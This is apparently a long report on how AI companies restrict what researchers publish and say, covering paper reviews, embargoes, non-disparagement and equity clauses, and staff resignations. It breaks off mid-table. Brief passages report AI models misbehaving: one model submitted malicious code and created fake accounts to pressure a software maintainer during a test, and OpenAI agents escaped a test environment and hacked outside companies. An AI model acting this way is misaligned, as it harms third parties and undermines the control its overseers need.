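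Some research subjects carry legal risks, and a company can reasonably want advice before publishing on them. But a public relations team has no special ability to judge whether a study of biased software is correct. In at least three cases, Google's reviewers asked authors not to present the company's technology in a negative light.

One of the papers was about systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. Their draft had raised concerns that such systems could spread disinformation, produce discriminatory results and contribute to political polarisation. The published version described systems that could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and no longer mentioned any Google product. In another paper, the authors softened a reference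 to mistakes by Google Translate.

The third paper showed that language models can reveal personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, told hundreds of colleagues in a February 2021 email that the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". He said they had also required the authors to delete references to Google technology and the finding about copyrighted text, and he called the edits "deeply insidious". Reuters quoted the email in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*.

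Google replied that it did not object to the subject and had only corrected legal terms that the authors had used inaccurately. That could explain removing a word such as "breach", but not "concerns", which is not a legal term. Google did let the authors publish their main discovery, which reflected poorly on the industry. The episode shows that a company can publish an unwelcome result and still keep readers from learning how worried the researchers were.

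### Protest, Mitchell's dismissal and Google's changes

Within days of Gebru's exit, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 outside supporters had signed a protest letter, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Vice later reported 2,040 signatures from employees and 2,658 from others. On 16 December the Ethical AI team wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that its research must be able to challenge the company's "short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas". The team also asked Google to offer Gebru a more senior job, apologise to her and commit publicly to academic integrity, Fortune (2020) reported.

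Mitchell ran a script that searched her work email for notes on alleged discrimination. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. According to Fortune (2021), the company said she had removed "confidential business-sensitive documents" and other employees' private data. Her lawyers said Google had fired her for raising concerns about race and gender equality. Any company would object to staff copying confidential files, but an employee who fears losing access to evidence of mistreatment has an obvious reason to copy it. Google never published enough for outsiders to weigh the two explanations.

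On the day Mitchell lost her job, Dean told staff that Google had finished its inquiry into Gebru's departure. He apologised for the company's lack of sensitivity but did not say what the inquiry had found. According to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021), he announced that Google would simplify its process for publishing research, handle sensitive departures differently, put more staff on employee retention and tie senior executives' pay partly to diversity goals.

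At a staff meeting the same day, Dean admitted that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Google was also testing a questionnaire that would sort papers by risk, so that most would need no extra vetting.

The questionnaire probably helped researchers with uncontroversial papers. A Google source told Simonite that for research on sensitive or commercially important subjects, the new rules meant more involvement by lawyers and product teams, who have the most reason to dislike an unfavourable result. Gebru had asked for an account of who had reviewed a paper and how, but none of the announced changes gave authors one.

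Google lost several allies over the dispute. Bengio left for Apple, a director who had worked at Google for 16 years resigned in protest, and the conference that accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor. Nine Democratic members of Congress questioned Pichai about the company's commitment to preventing harm from AI. Mitchell had told executives beforehand that publishing the paper would support the argument that Google could police itself.

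In April 2021, several founding editors of a new journal on AI ethics proposed that industry researchers disclose who had vetted their papers and how. This disclosure would take little effort. With it, readers of Carlini's paper would have known that lawyers had edited it, even if they could not see the original wording.

### Google DeepMind's tighter rules

By 2025 language models had become central to Google's business, and its AI laboratory had more to lose by publishing. In April the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to release research. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" now faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release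 of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. Those papers described the design behind most modern language models, including those later built by rivals such as OpenAI.

An embargo like this protects a commercial advantage and need not suppress criticism. More worryingly, Ars Technica's *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025) recounted that three former researchers said DeepMind was also especially reluctant to share papers that made its Gemini models look worse than other companies' models. Such a comparison may contain nothing that a competitor could copy, but customers and regulators could use it, particularly if it concerns safety.

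According to a summary by Joshua Berkowitz, DeepMind answered that researchers learn early in the new process what they will be able to publish, which saves them wasted effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Early notice does help researchers, whose careers depend on publishing. But the number of papers doesn't answer the complaint, because a company can publish hundreds while holding back the few that embarrass it. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that many DeepMind staff have signed a non-disparagement clause, to which some objected in November 2026. Researchers who signed it may hesitate to describe the withheld papers even after they leave.

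### OpenAI's economists

Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI, left in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research there. In a farewell message, he described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm for the company. Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* drew on four anonymous sources, who said that the company's perceived retreat from publishing research had contributed to at least one other departure from the team. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI had become "more guarded" about its findings, including data on jobs that AI might replace.

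Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that the company should act as a responsible leader and take agency for outcomes. OpenAI also said it had hired a chief economist and widened its economic research, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

Kwon has a point that a company whose products may put people out of work should do more than describe the problem. That is a good reason to study remedies as well as the damage, but not to publish less about the damage. A larger team could also produce more research without being any freer to report bad news.

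The two sides may sincerely disagree because formal reviews often don't record this kind of pressure. Economists who expect managers to resist a study of job losses may choose another subject. The company then has no draft to reject, and its records show a high approval rate.

### Outside evaluators

Work by outsiders could fill some of these gaps, but companies have sought control over that too. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company should not edit the main findings that outside evaluators publish, and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Yet until at least 5 October both companies were demanding strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (summarised in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The companies worried that evaluators working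 in their offices could carry secrets to rivals.

Anthropic disputed part of this account. It said it let evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied wanting to approve entire reports. It said that it normally removes confidential details and that evaluators may tell readers if the cuts are large.

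OpenAI's rule on large cuts would also suit staff papers, because a reader who knows that the company removed a section can at least ask why. Staff who informally share unpublished results with evaluators take a greater risk. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* reported that by October 2026 OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers said that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs.

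### The unflattering papers that companies do publish

AI companies also publish findings that make them look bad. While working at Microsoft, before she joined Google, Gebru co-wrote a study showing that commercial face analysis, including Microsoft's, worked much worse on dark-skinned women. She gave her bosses little notice that the study would include their product. A product manager questioned her about it, and Microsoft's research laboratory then promoted a newspaper article about the study on its homepage. Microsoft kept its researchers fairly separate from the people who sold its products, which may explain why it reacted calmly.

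A recent example is Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident" (October 2026). During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the company's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". The company probably would not have published that description if its lawyers rewrote every worrying sentence.

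Such a publication is what Toner's paper calls a costly signal, because it gives critics and competitors something to quote. It shows that an embarrassing result can get through the company's review. But it is weaker evidence of openness than publishing a failure that only the company's own staff had seen. The institute had run the test and published its own investigation, so Anthropic could not have kept the incident secret.

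Even when a company publishes many unflattering studies, outsiders can't tell from them how many others it held back. A company that publishes ten in a year may have held back none or thirty. Dean said in 2020 that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year. That figure doesn't count the papers that reviewers stopped or reflect the changes they demanded in the rest.

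No published study appears to measure how often AI companies hold back unfavourable results. Researchers could compare company papers with university papers on the same subject, but a difference might only mean that companies study different models or have better data. In medicine, US law partly solves this problem by requiring companies to register many drug trials near the start, so outsiders can look for trials whose results never appeared. AI companies could similarly register major safety tests before anyone knows the results.

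Companies could also use the records they already have. Google's 41% figure for late approvals came from its internal review data, so at least one company could count which papers it approved, delayed, changed or stopped. An outside auditor could read a sample of the drafts, sort them by whether the results favoured the company, and compare what happened to each group. This would test whether reviewers treat favourable and unfavourable results alike, though it would miss studies that researchers never dared to begin.

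## Confidentiality, non-disparagement and equity terms

The contracts that researchers sign can restrict what they say for the rest of their lives, long after the company can no longer review their papers. In May 2024 the news site Vox published documents showing that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it and had threatened that those who refused could lose their shares. OpenAI stopped requiring the promise within days and released most former staff from it. Anthropic began removing milder terms that summer. Google DeepMind did not change its contracts until 2026, and then only for new hires.

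### Four different restrictions

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise to keep information confidential, though journalists often use the name for any contract that keeps staff quiet. Companies have also used three other kinds of contract term, which work differently. Suppose Ines, whose company cut short its cyberattack tests, has left and wants to write about what happened.

| Term | What it does | What Ines might want to publish |
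|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Forbids her to reveal information that isn't public | "The company planned three weeks of tests and stopped after nine days." |
| Non-disparagement | Forbids her to criticise the company, even with public facts | "The company's own published report shows that it launched this model too soon." |
| Hidden agreement | Forbids her to reveal what she signed | "I can't comment, because I promised not to criticise the company." |
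| Power over shares | Lets the company cancel her shares or stop her selling them | "The company should test for longer." She may publish this, but it could cost her the shares. |

Confidentiality covers both flattering and damaging facts, so Ines could break it by praising a secret safety technique in too much detail. If she has promised not to criticise the company and must also hide the agreement, readers may take her silence to mean that she has no complaints, and she can't correct them. The company's power over her shares could deter Ines from speaking even if she had signed nothing else, although it doesn't ban any statement.

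### OpenAI's exit agreement

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, described an exit agreement that barred former staff from ever criticising OpenAI and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity, the shares or similar units they had already earned. Start-up staff often receive most of their pay as equity. Because OpenAI is a private company, its employees and former employees usually can't sell their equity until the company arranges a sale, called a tender offer.

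Documents that Vox obtained show how OpenAI pressured departing staff to sign. OpenAI told staff in a termination letter that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units. By signing, they would give up legal claims against OpenAI and accept the ban on criticism. In two cases the papers expired after only seven days. When one person asked for another week to review them, an OpenAI representative repeated the deadline. Another person wanted two more weeks, and the company warned them that not signing "could impact your equity".

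Most people signed. When one person who refused hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped mentioning cancellation and instead told him he would be shut out of future share sales. This was nearly as serious, because shares he could not sell would be worth much less to him. The founding documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity gave it absolute discretion over who could take part in sales and let it reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero.

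OpenAI offered departing staff little in return for their silence except equity they had already earned. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". A contract generally needs each side to give the other something new, which may be one reason to doubt that a court would have enforced the agreement. But few people would want to test that with most of their savings at stake.

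Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as AI approached human ability. He refused to sign away his right to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* put the equity at stake at about $2 million, and he estimated that it would have made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. The confidentiality terms he had accepted when he was hired still bound him, so he could say that he distrusted OpenAI but couldn't reveal secrets to show why.

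Piper first reported that Kokotajlo had given up the money. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI then told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore did not lose his equity, but he risked it, because when he refused to sign he could not have known he would keep it.

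Sam Altman apologised on 18 May, a day after the first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, though he should have. Yet he had signed the equity company's founding documents in April 2023. That doesn't prove he had read the clause, since chief executives do sign long documents drafted by lawyers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, has less of an excuse, because he had signed a termination letter that stated the threat plainly. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

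On 22 May OpenAI announced that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former staff from existing clauses, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, attribute these changes to press coverage and say that the law offered little protection. They are campaigning for a new law, but the dates support their explanation. Even if OpenAI was already revising its paperwork, it released former staff only after the articles appeared.

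Releasing people from a non-disparagement agreement did not automatically let them talk about the agreement. In the forum discussion *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former employee described feeling unable to say "OpenAI released me from my non-disparagement agreement", because that would reveal the agreement had existed. The former employee emailed the personnel department for permission and got it, but others may have stayed quiet.

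### What the threat is worth

The threat of losing shares can silence someone even if the company is unlikely to carry it out. Suppose Ines has vested shares worth $2 million, about what Kokotajlo had at stake, and can sell them only when the company runs a sale. She would pay $50,000 to publish her criticism. Her expected loss from speaking is the value of the shares she could lose multiplied by the chance of losing them.

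If the company might cancel her shares, a 2.5% chance is enough to outweigh the benefit, since 2.5% of $2 million is $50,000. If it might only bar her from selling them, and she values shares she can't sell at half as much, she stands to lose $1 million, so she would have to believe there was a 5% chance of being barred. A company rarely has to carry out a threat that works, so Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity was less comforting than it sounded.

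Ines would also get little of the benefit from her warning, though she would bear the whole risk to her shares. If her article led the company to finish the tests and this prevented $10 million of damage by hackers, the people who would have been hacked would save that money.

Actual employees are less calculating than this. One former OpenAI employee signed the agreement and later sold all their OpenAI equity to avoid a conflict of interest. They wrote in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that it had probably never occurred to them that the company could take the equity back or block a sale. Lawyers had since advised that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Most people signed, but that doesn't show how much criticism OpenAI suppressed, because some of them may have had none to make.

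### The complaint to the SEC

In a letter made public in July 2024, a lawyer for anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. The main issue was Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities law violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

According to the letter, as summarised in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), OpenAI's agreements barred staff from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them waive any whistleblower awards. The SEC pays successful whistleblowers a share of large penalties, partly to make up for the risk to their careers, so waiving the award gives staff less reason to come forward. The lawyer also objected that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

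OpenAI's quick corrections would not necessarily have protected it from a penalty. In 2015, in its first case under the rule, the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR over the wording of a confidentiality statement. KBR had agreed to correct the text and contact people who had signed it. In August 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that he was concerned OpenAI's agreements might be stopping staff from making protected disclosures to regulators. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements.

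*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), by the whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, presented the case as a defence of staff with concerns about AI safety. The rule is narrower, because securities law largely concerns what companies tell investors. If Ines's company had told investors that it tested every model for three weeks, she could report a possible false statement to the SEC, and the company could not use her contract to stop her. If it had told them nothing about testing, the rule would probably not help her. In either case, it would not protect a newspaper article.

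### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in 2024 that the company had also used non-disparagement terms. They appeared in some employment contracts outside the United States and by default in its severance agreements, which give departing staff extra pay in return for certain promises. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity.

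That is an important difference from OpenAI. If a company offers Ines $50,000 in severance for her silence, she can refuse and still leave with everything she has earned. The employment lawyer Shen (2024) writes in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* that non-disparagement clauses had been standard in separation agreements for years. But a payment can still keep the public from learning about a danger, and McCandlish conceded that the routine use of such clauses conflicted with Anthropic's mission.

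Anthropic began removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard agreements on 1 June 2024. It told people who had already signed such a clause that they could disclose this, and that it would not enforce the clause against anyone who raised safety concerns. This exception leaves some uncertainty that a full release would have avoided, because a former employee with a complaint about, say, a misleading sales claim has to guess whether Anthropic will regard it as a safety concern.

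McCandlish also wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether staff could mention them. A reader who had seen some of the agreements replied that they had clearly forbidden it. If so, Anthropic had used secret agreements much like OpenAI's, though without the threat to shares.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic said it would continue to honour mutual non-disparagement agreements. It has to keep its own promise not to criticise the other person, but it could release that person from theirs. The exception could matter because senior people with lawyers are probably the most likely to have negotiated a mutual agreement, and they often know the most.

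### Contracts and shares in 2026

The main dispute of 2026 was over Google DeepMind's contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October over Google's growing military work. She told the BBC that she would ignore a clause that barred her for life from criticising Google. Colleagues in Britain then found similar clauses in their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion about them, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which summarised a Washington Post investigation.

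Many of DeepMind's staff had agreed to the clause as a condition of being hired. Unlike employees who sign when they leave, they gave up the right to criticise the company before seeing how it behaved.

Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and that it had removed the part that lasts beyond employment from new contracts. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credited Liguori with helping force this change. International Business Times UK confirmed in *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) that existing contracts did not change. Staff want Google to delete the old clauses too, and the company would lose almost nothing by doing so if it does not intend to use them.

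The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) listed no known whistleblower or retaliation incidents at Anthropic since the previous summer's review. Meta, by contrast, has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

Anthropic's control over share sales has mattered less since its stock market listing in November 2026. Shareholders in a listed company can normally sell on an exchange without asking the company, although staff often have to wait some months after the listing. Staff who hold shares still have a financial reason to keep quiet, because a damaging disclosure could lower the share price.

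OpenAI, which is still private, told Vox in 2024 that former employees had historically been able to sell their equity at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. It also promised not to cancel vested units. Neither statement removes its power to decide who may sell. Unless OpenAI has rewritten the clauses that grant this power, former employees who criticise the company have to trust it to let them sell.

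Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, avoided some of these pressures by leaving early. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before his equity would have begun to vest. He said that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He gave up only unvested equity, as people leaving a job ordinarily do, so his case is little evidence of whether staff with vested shares feel free to speak. He also still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

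### What confidentiality can justify

AI companies have good reasons to keep some secrets. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it without the company's safeguards. Publishing details of an unfixed security flaw, or a reliable way to get a model to help make weapons, could let readers cause serious harm. Companies also spend heavily on training methods that a rival could copy. Even staff who think AI development is moving too fast may want those methods to stay secret, because a leak could speed up other companies.

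None of this justifies forbidding people to criticise a company using public facts. Liguori objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon signed in 2021 to provide Israel with cloud services. Newspapers had covered the contract, and her opinion of it gave rivals and hackers nothing they could use. Knowing that someone has signed an agreement wouldn't help them either. A company can sue a former employee who leaks a dangerous secret, so it does not need the power to take back her pay whenever it chooses.

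Confidentiality agreements can also be too broad. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warned that companies can use broad non-disclosure agreements to get around whistleblower laws unless those laws make such agreements unenforceable. A contract that covers all internal information protects the fact that Ines's tests lasted nine days as strictly as the model's weights. The company could argue that disclosing the length of the tests would show attackers which abilities it has examined least, but they would not learn how to misuse the model from it.

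Vague rules also make it hard to judge a dismissal. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the three researchers OpenAI fired over sensitive information, called that reason a pretext. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the information was.

A narrower contract could name the kinds of information staff must protect, such as weights, security flaws and training methods, and set an end date for each. Ines would then know before publishing whether the length of a test was on the list. If the company added it, she could ask why.

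## Public criticism and resignations by staff

Staff who are free to criticise their company can speak while they still work there, sign a letter with colleagues, or resign and explain why. People at AI companies did all three in 2026. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that drew more than 100 million views, and colleagues who still worked there publicly agreed with much of it. It is hard to establish whether such criticism changes what the companies do, because AI agents had broken into other companies' computers that summer, which gave developers another reason to slow down.

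### Two cases from 2024

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, which researched how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power. In May 2024 both resigned, and the company dissolved the team almost immediately.

Explaining his decision on X, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities until they "reached a breaking point" (quoted in Nolan, 2025). His most specific complaint was that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get enough computing power for its research. Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. He did not say how much computing power the team had received, which would have shown whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

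Leike's complaint is evidence that an important team at OpenAI could not get what it needed. It does not establish Lawfare's broader conclusion that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risks seriously, because OpenAI might have been paying for similar work elsewhere in the company.

The following month 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked his shares by refusing to sign its exit agreement. The four who still worked there signed anonymously, as did two who had left. The other signatories were Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Ramana Kumar, who used to work there. They wanted protection from retaliation and complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking outside their companies, according to South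 China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked companies for four commitments:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't punish critics by taking away pay they have already earned.
2. Let current and former staff report risks anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
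3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed, and pointed to its anonymous reporting line. It had already started to drop its non-disparagement clauses, so the first request required little further change. The reporting line met only part of the second request, because it leads to the company's own compliance staff. OpenAI has not accepted the fourth request, and still treats leaks to the media as misconduct.

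### Critics who kept their jobs

The anonymous signatures suggest that serving staff thought it risky to criticise OpenAI openly. Some have since criticised it under their own names. When OpenAI launched Sora, an app for sharing AI-generated videos, in autumn 2025, the safety researcher Boaz Barak wrote that it was too early for the company to congratulate itself on avoiding the faults of other social media. Barak still worked at OpenAI in July 2026. He is also a professor at Harvard, so losing the job would have hurt him less than it would have hurt most of his colleagues.

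In October 2025, Joshua Achiam publicly criticised OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits that had been critical of the company. He led OpenAI's mission alignment team, which was meant to help keep the company true to its mission. A lawyer at Encode, one of the nonprofits, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand for private messages. Achiam wrote on X that he was speaking at "possibly a risk to my whole career" and that "this doesn't seem great". He warned that OpenAI must not become a frightening power. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas as part of the company's legal fight with Elon Musk.

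OpenAI did not publicly punish Achiam. In February 2026 it disbanded his team and made him chief futurist. He left in July, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). There is no evidence that these changes were connected to his criticism, and the four-month gap makes retaliation seem less likely. But an employee in that position can rarely be sure whether a reorganisation is a punishment, and neither can colleagues who are deciding whether to speak.

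Achiam and Barak both commented on matters that were already public, and OpenAI evidently tolerated that. Their experience is weak evidence of what would happen to someone like Ines, the researcher whose company cut its cyberattack tests from three weeks to nine days, if she published the length of the tests.

### The letter of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of several frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website listed 1,171 signatories at one point, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 in early August.

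The signatories wrote that leading AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

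The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to do it if it ever became necessary. This helps explain why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. Signing was hardly dissent for many of their staff, because they were agreeing with their own bosses.

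Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that the world must coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a more confrontational letter earlier in the year. They urged their own companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on how it could use AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Their employers could grant or refuse that request, whereas a company could agree fully with the July letter without changing anything it did, because that letter was addressed to a government.

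### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

On 8 September, Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that both companies were behaving irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

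He wrote that the people building AI earnestly think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. He also wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", in a passage quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Anthropic's staff, he argued, understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect no competitor to act responsibly.

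An Anthropic researcher who quit said the companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure the researchers are under, though he did not call it fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also said private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. He said he was leaving the industry and called on other staff to rethink their work, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported.

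Coxon published no documents and relied on what he had seen and heard at work. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. He had had little time to learn what the company's executives privately feared. He had been at Anthropic for only four months by his own account, and for six weeks according to some critics, as the blogger paddo (2026) noted in *I Agree With Jacob*.

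Two colleagues with more relevant jobs then supported him. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

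Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes him as adding, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He pointed to models that had hacked their way out of test environments without being asked to. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

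Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at Anthropic hold these fears and that the technical problem is unsolved, but they did not endorse all of Coxon's case. Hubinger thinks a company without a plan can still be doing its best, while Coxon thinks it is irresponsible to continue without one. Hubinger and Coxon could therefore agree on every fact about Anthropic and still disagree about whether to work there.

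People outside Anthropic share their fears. Nolan compared Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical answer for extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5%, or 10% when the question specified a loss of control over AI. The survey questions did not have the ten-year limit of Hubinger's estimate, so Hubinger is considerably more pessimistic than the typical respondent.

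Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appeared in ABC7 San Francisco's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). According to paddo, Anthropic later told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

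paddo compared Amodei's essay with Coxon's posts and found that they agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' abilities might be necessary. Amodei wrote that pacing need not mean halting training or technical progress. In paddo's view, Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is a bit harsh, because regulators and future plaintiffs can now quote Amodei's words against the company. It is true, though, that he conceded the premise of Coxon's argument and rejected the conclusion.

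### Robinson's essay

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He had also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches.

Robinson mainly criticized the company's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. This approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", he wrote (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He argued that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable, and gave the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example. He asked readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware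 gangs and lock up hospitals.

David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where overlapping safeguards keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. According to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026), new rules and laws would not be enough because OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) reported that he told NPR the "culture is broken".

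Robinson had written that OpenAI improves its safeguards after each failure, and that this pattern is the problem. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, which doesn't address the criticism.

Readers can check more of Robinson's case than of Coxon's. OpenAI publicly calls its method "iterative deployment", and it has admitted what happened at Hugging Face. That incident fits his argument imperfectly, because the agents escaped during testing, not after a product launch. He could answer that a company used to fixing things afterwards will treat its tests the same way. He was well placed to judge the company's culture, but outsiders can't confirm his judgement from one incident.

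### What makes each form believable

The idea of a costly signal from Helen Toner's paper applies to people as well as companies. A warning is more believable if the speaker gives something up to make it. But the sacrifice shows only that the speaker is sincere, since someone can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief.

| Form | What it may cost | What it tells outsiders | What the critic loses |
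|---|---|---|---|
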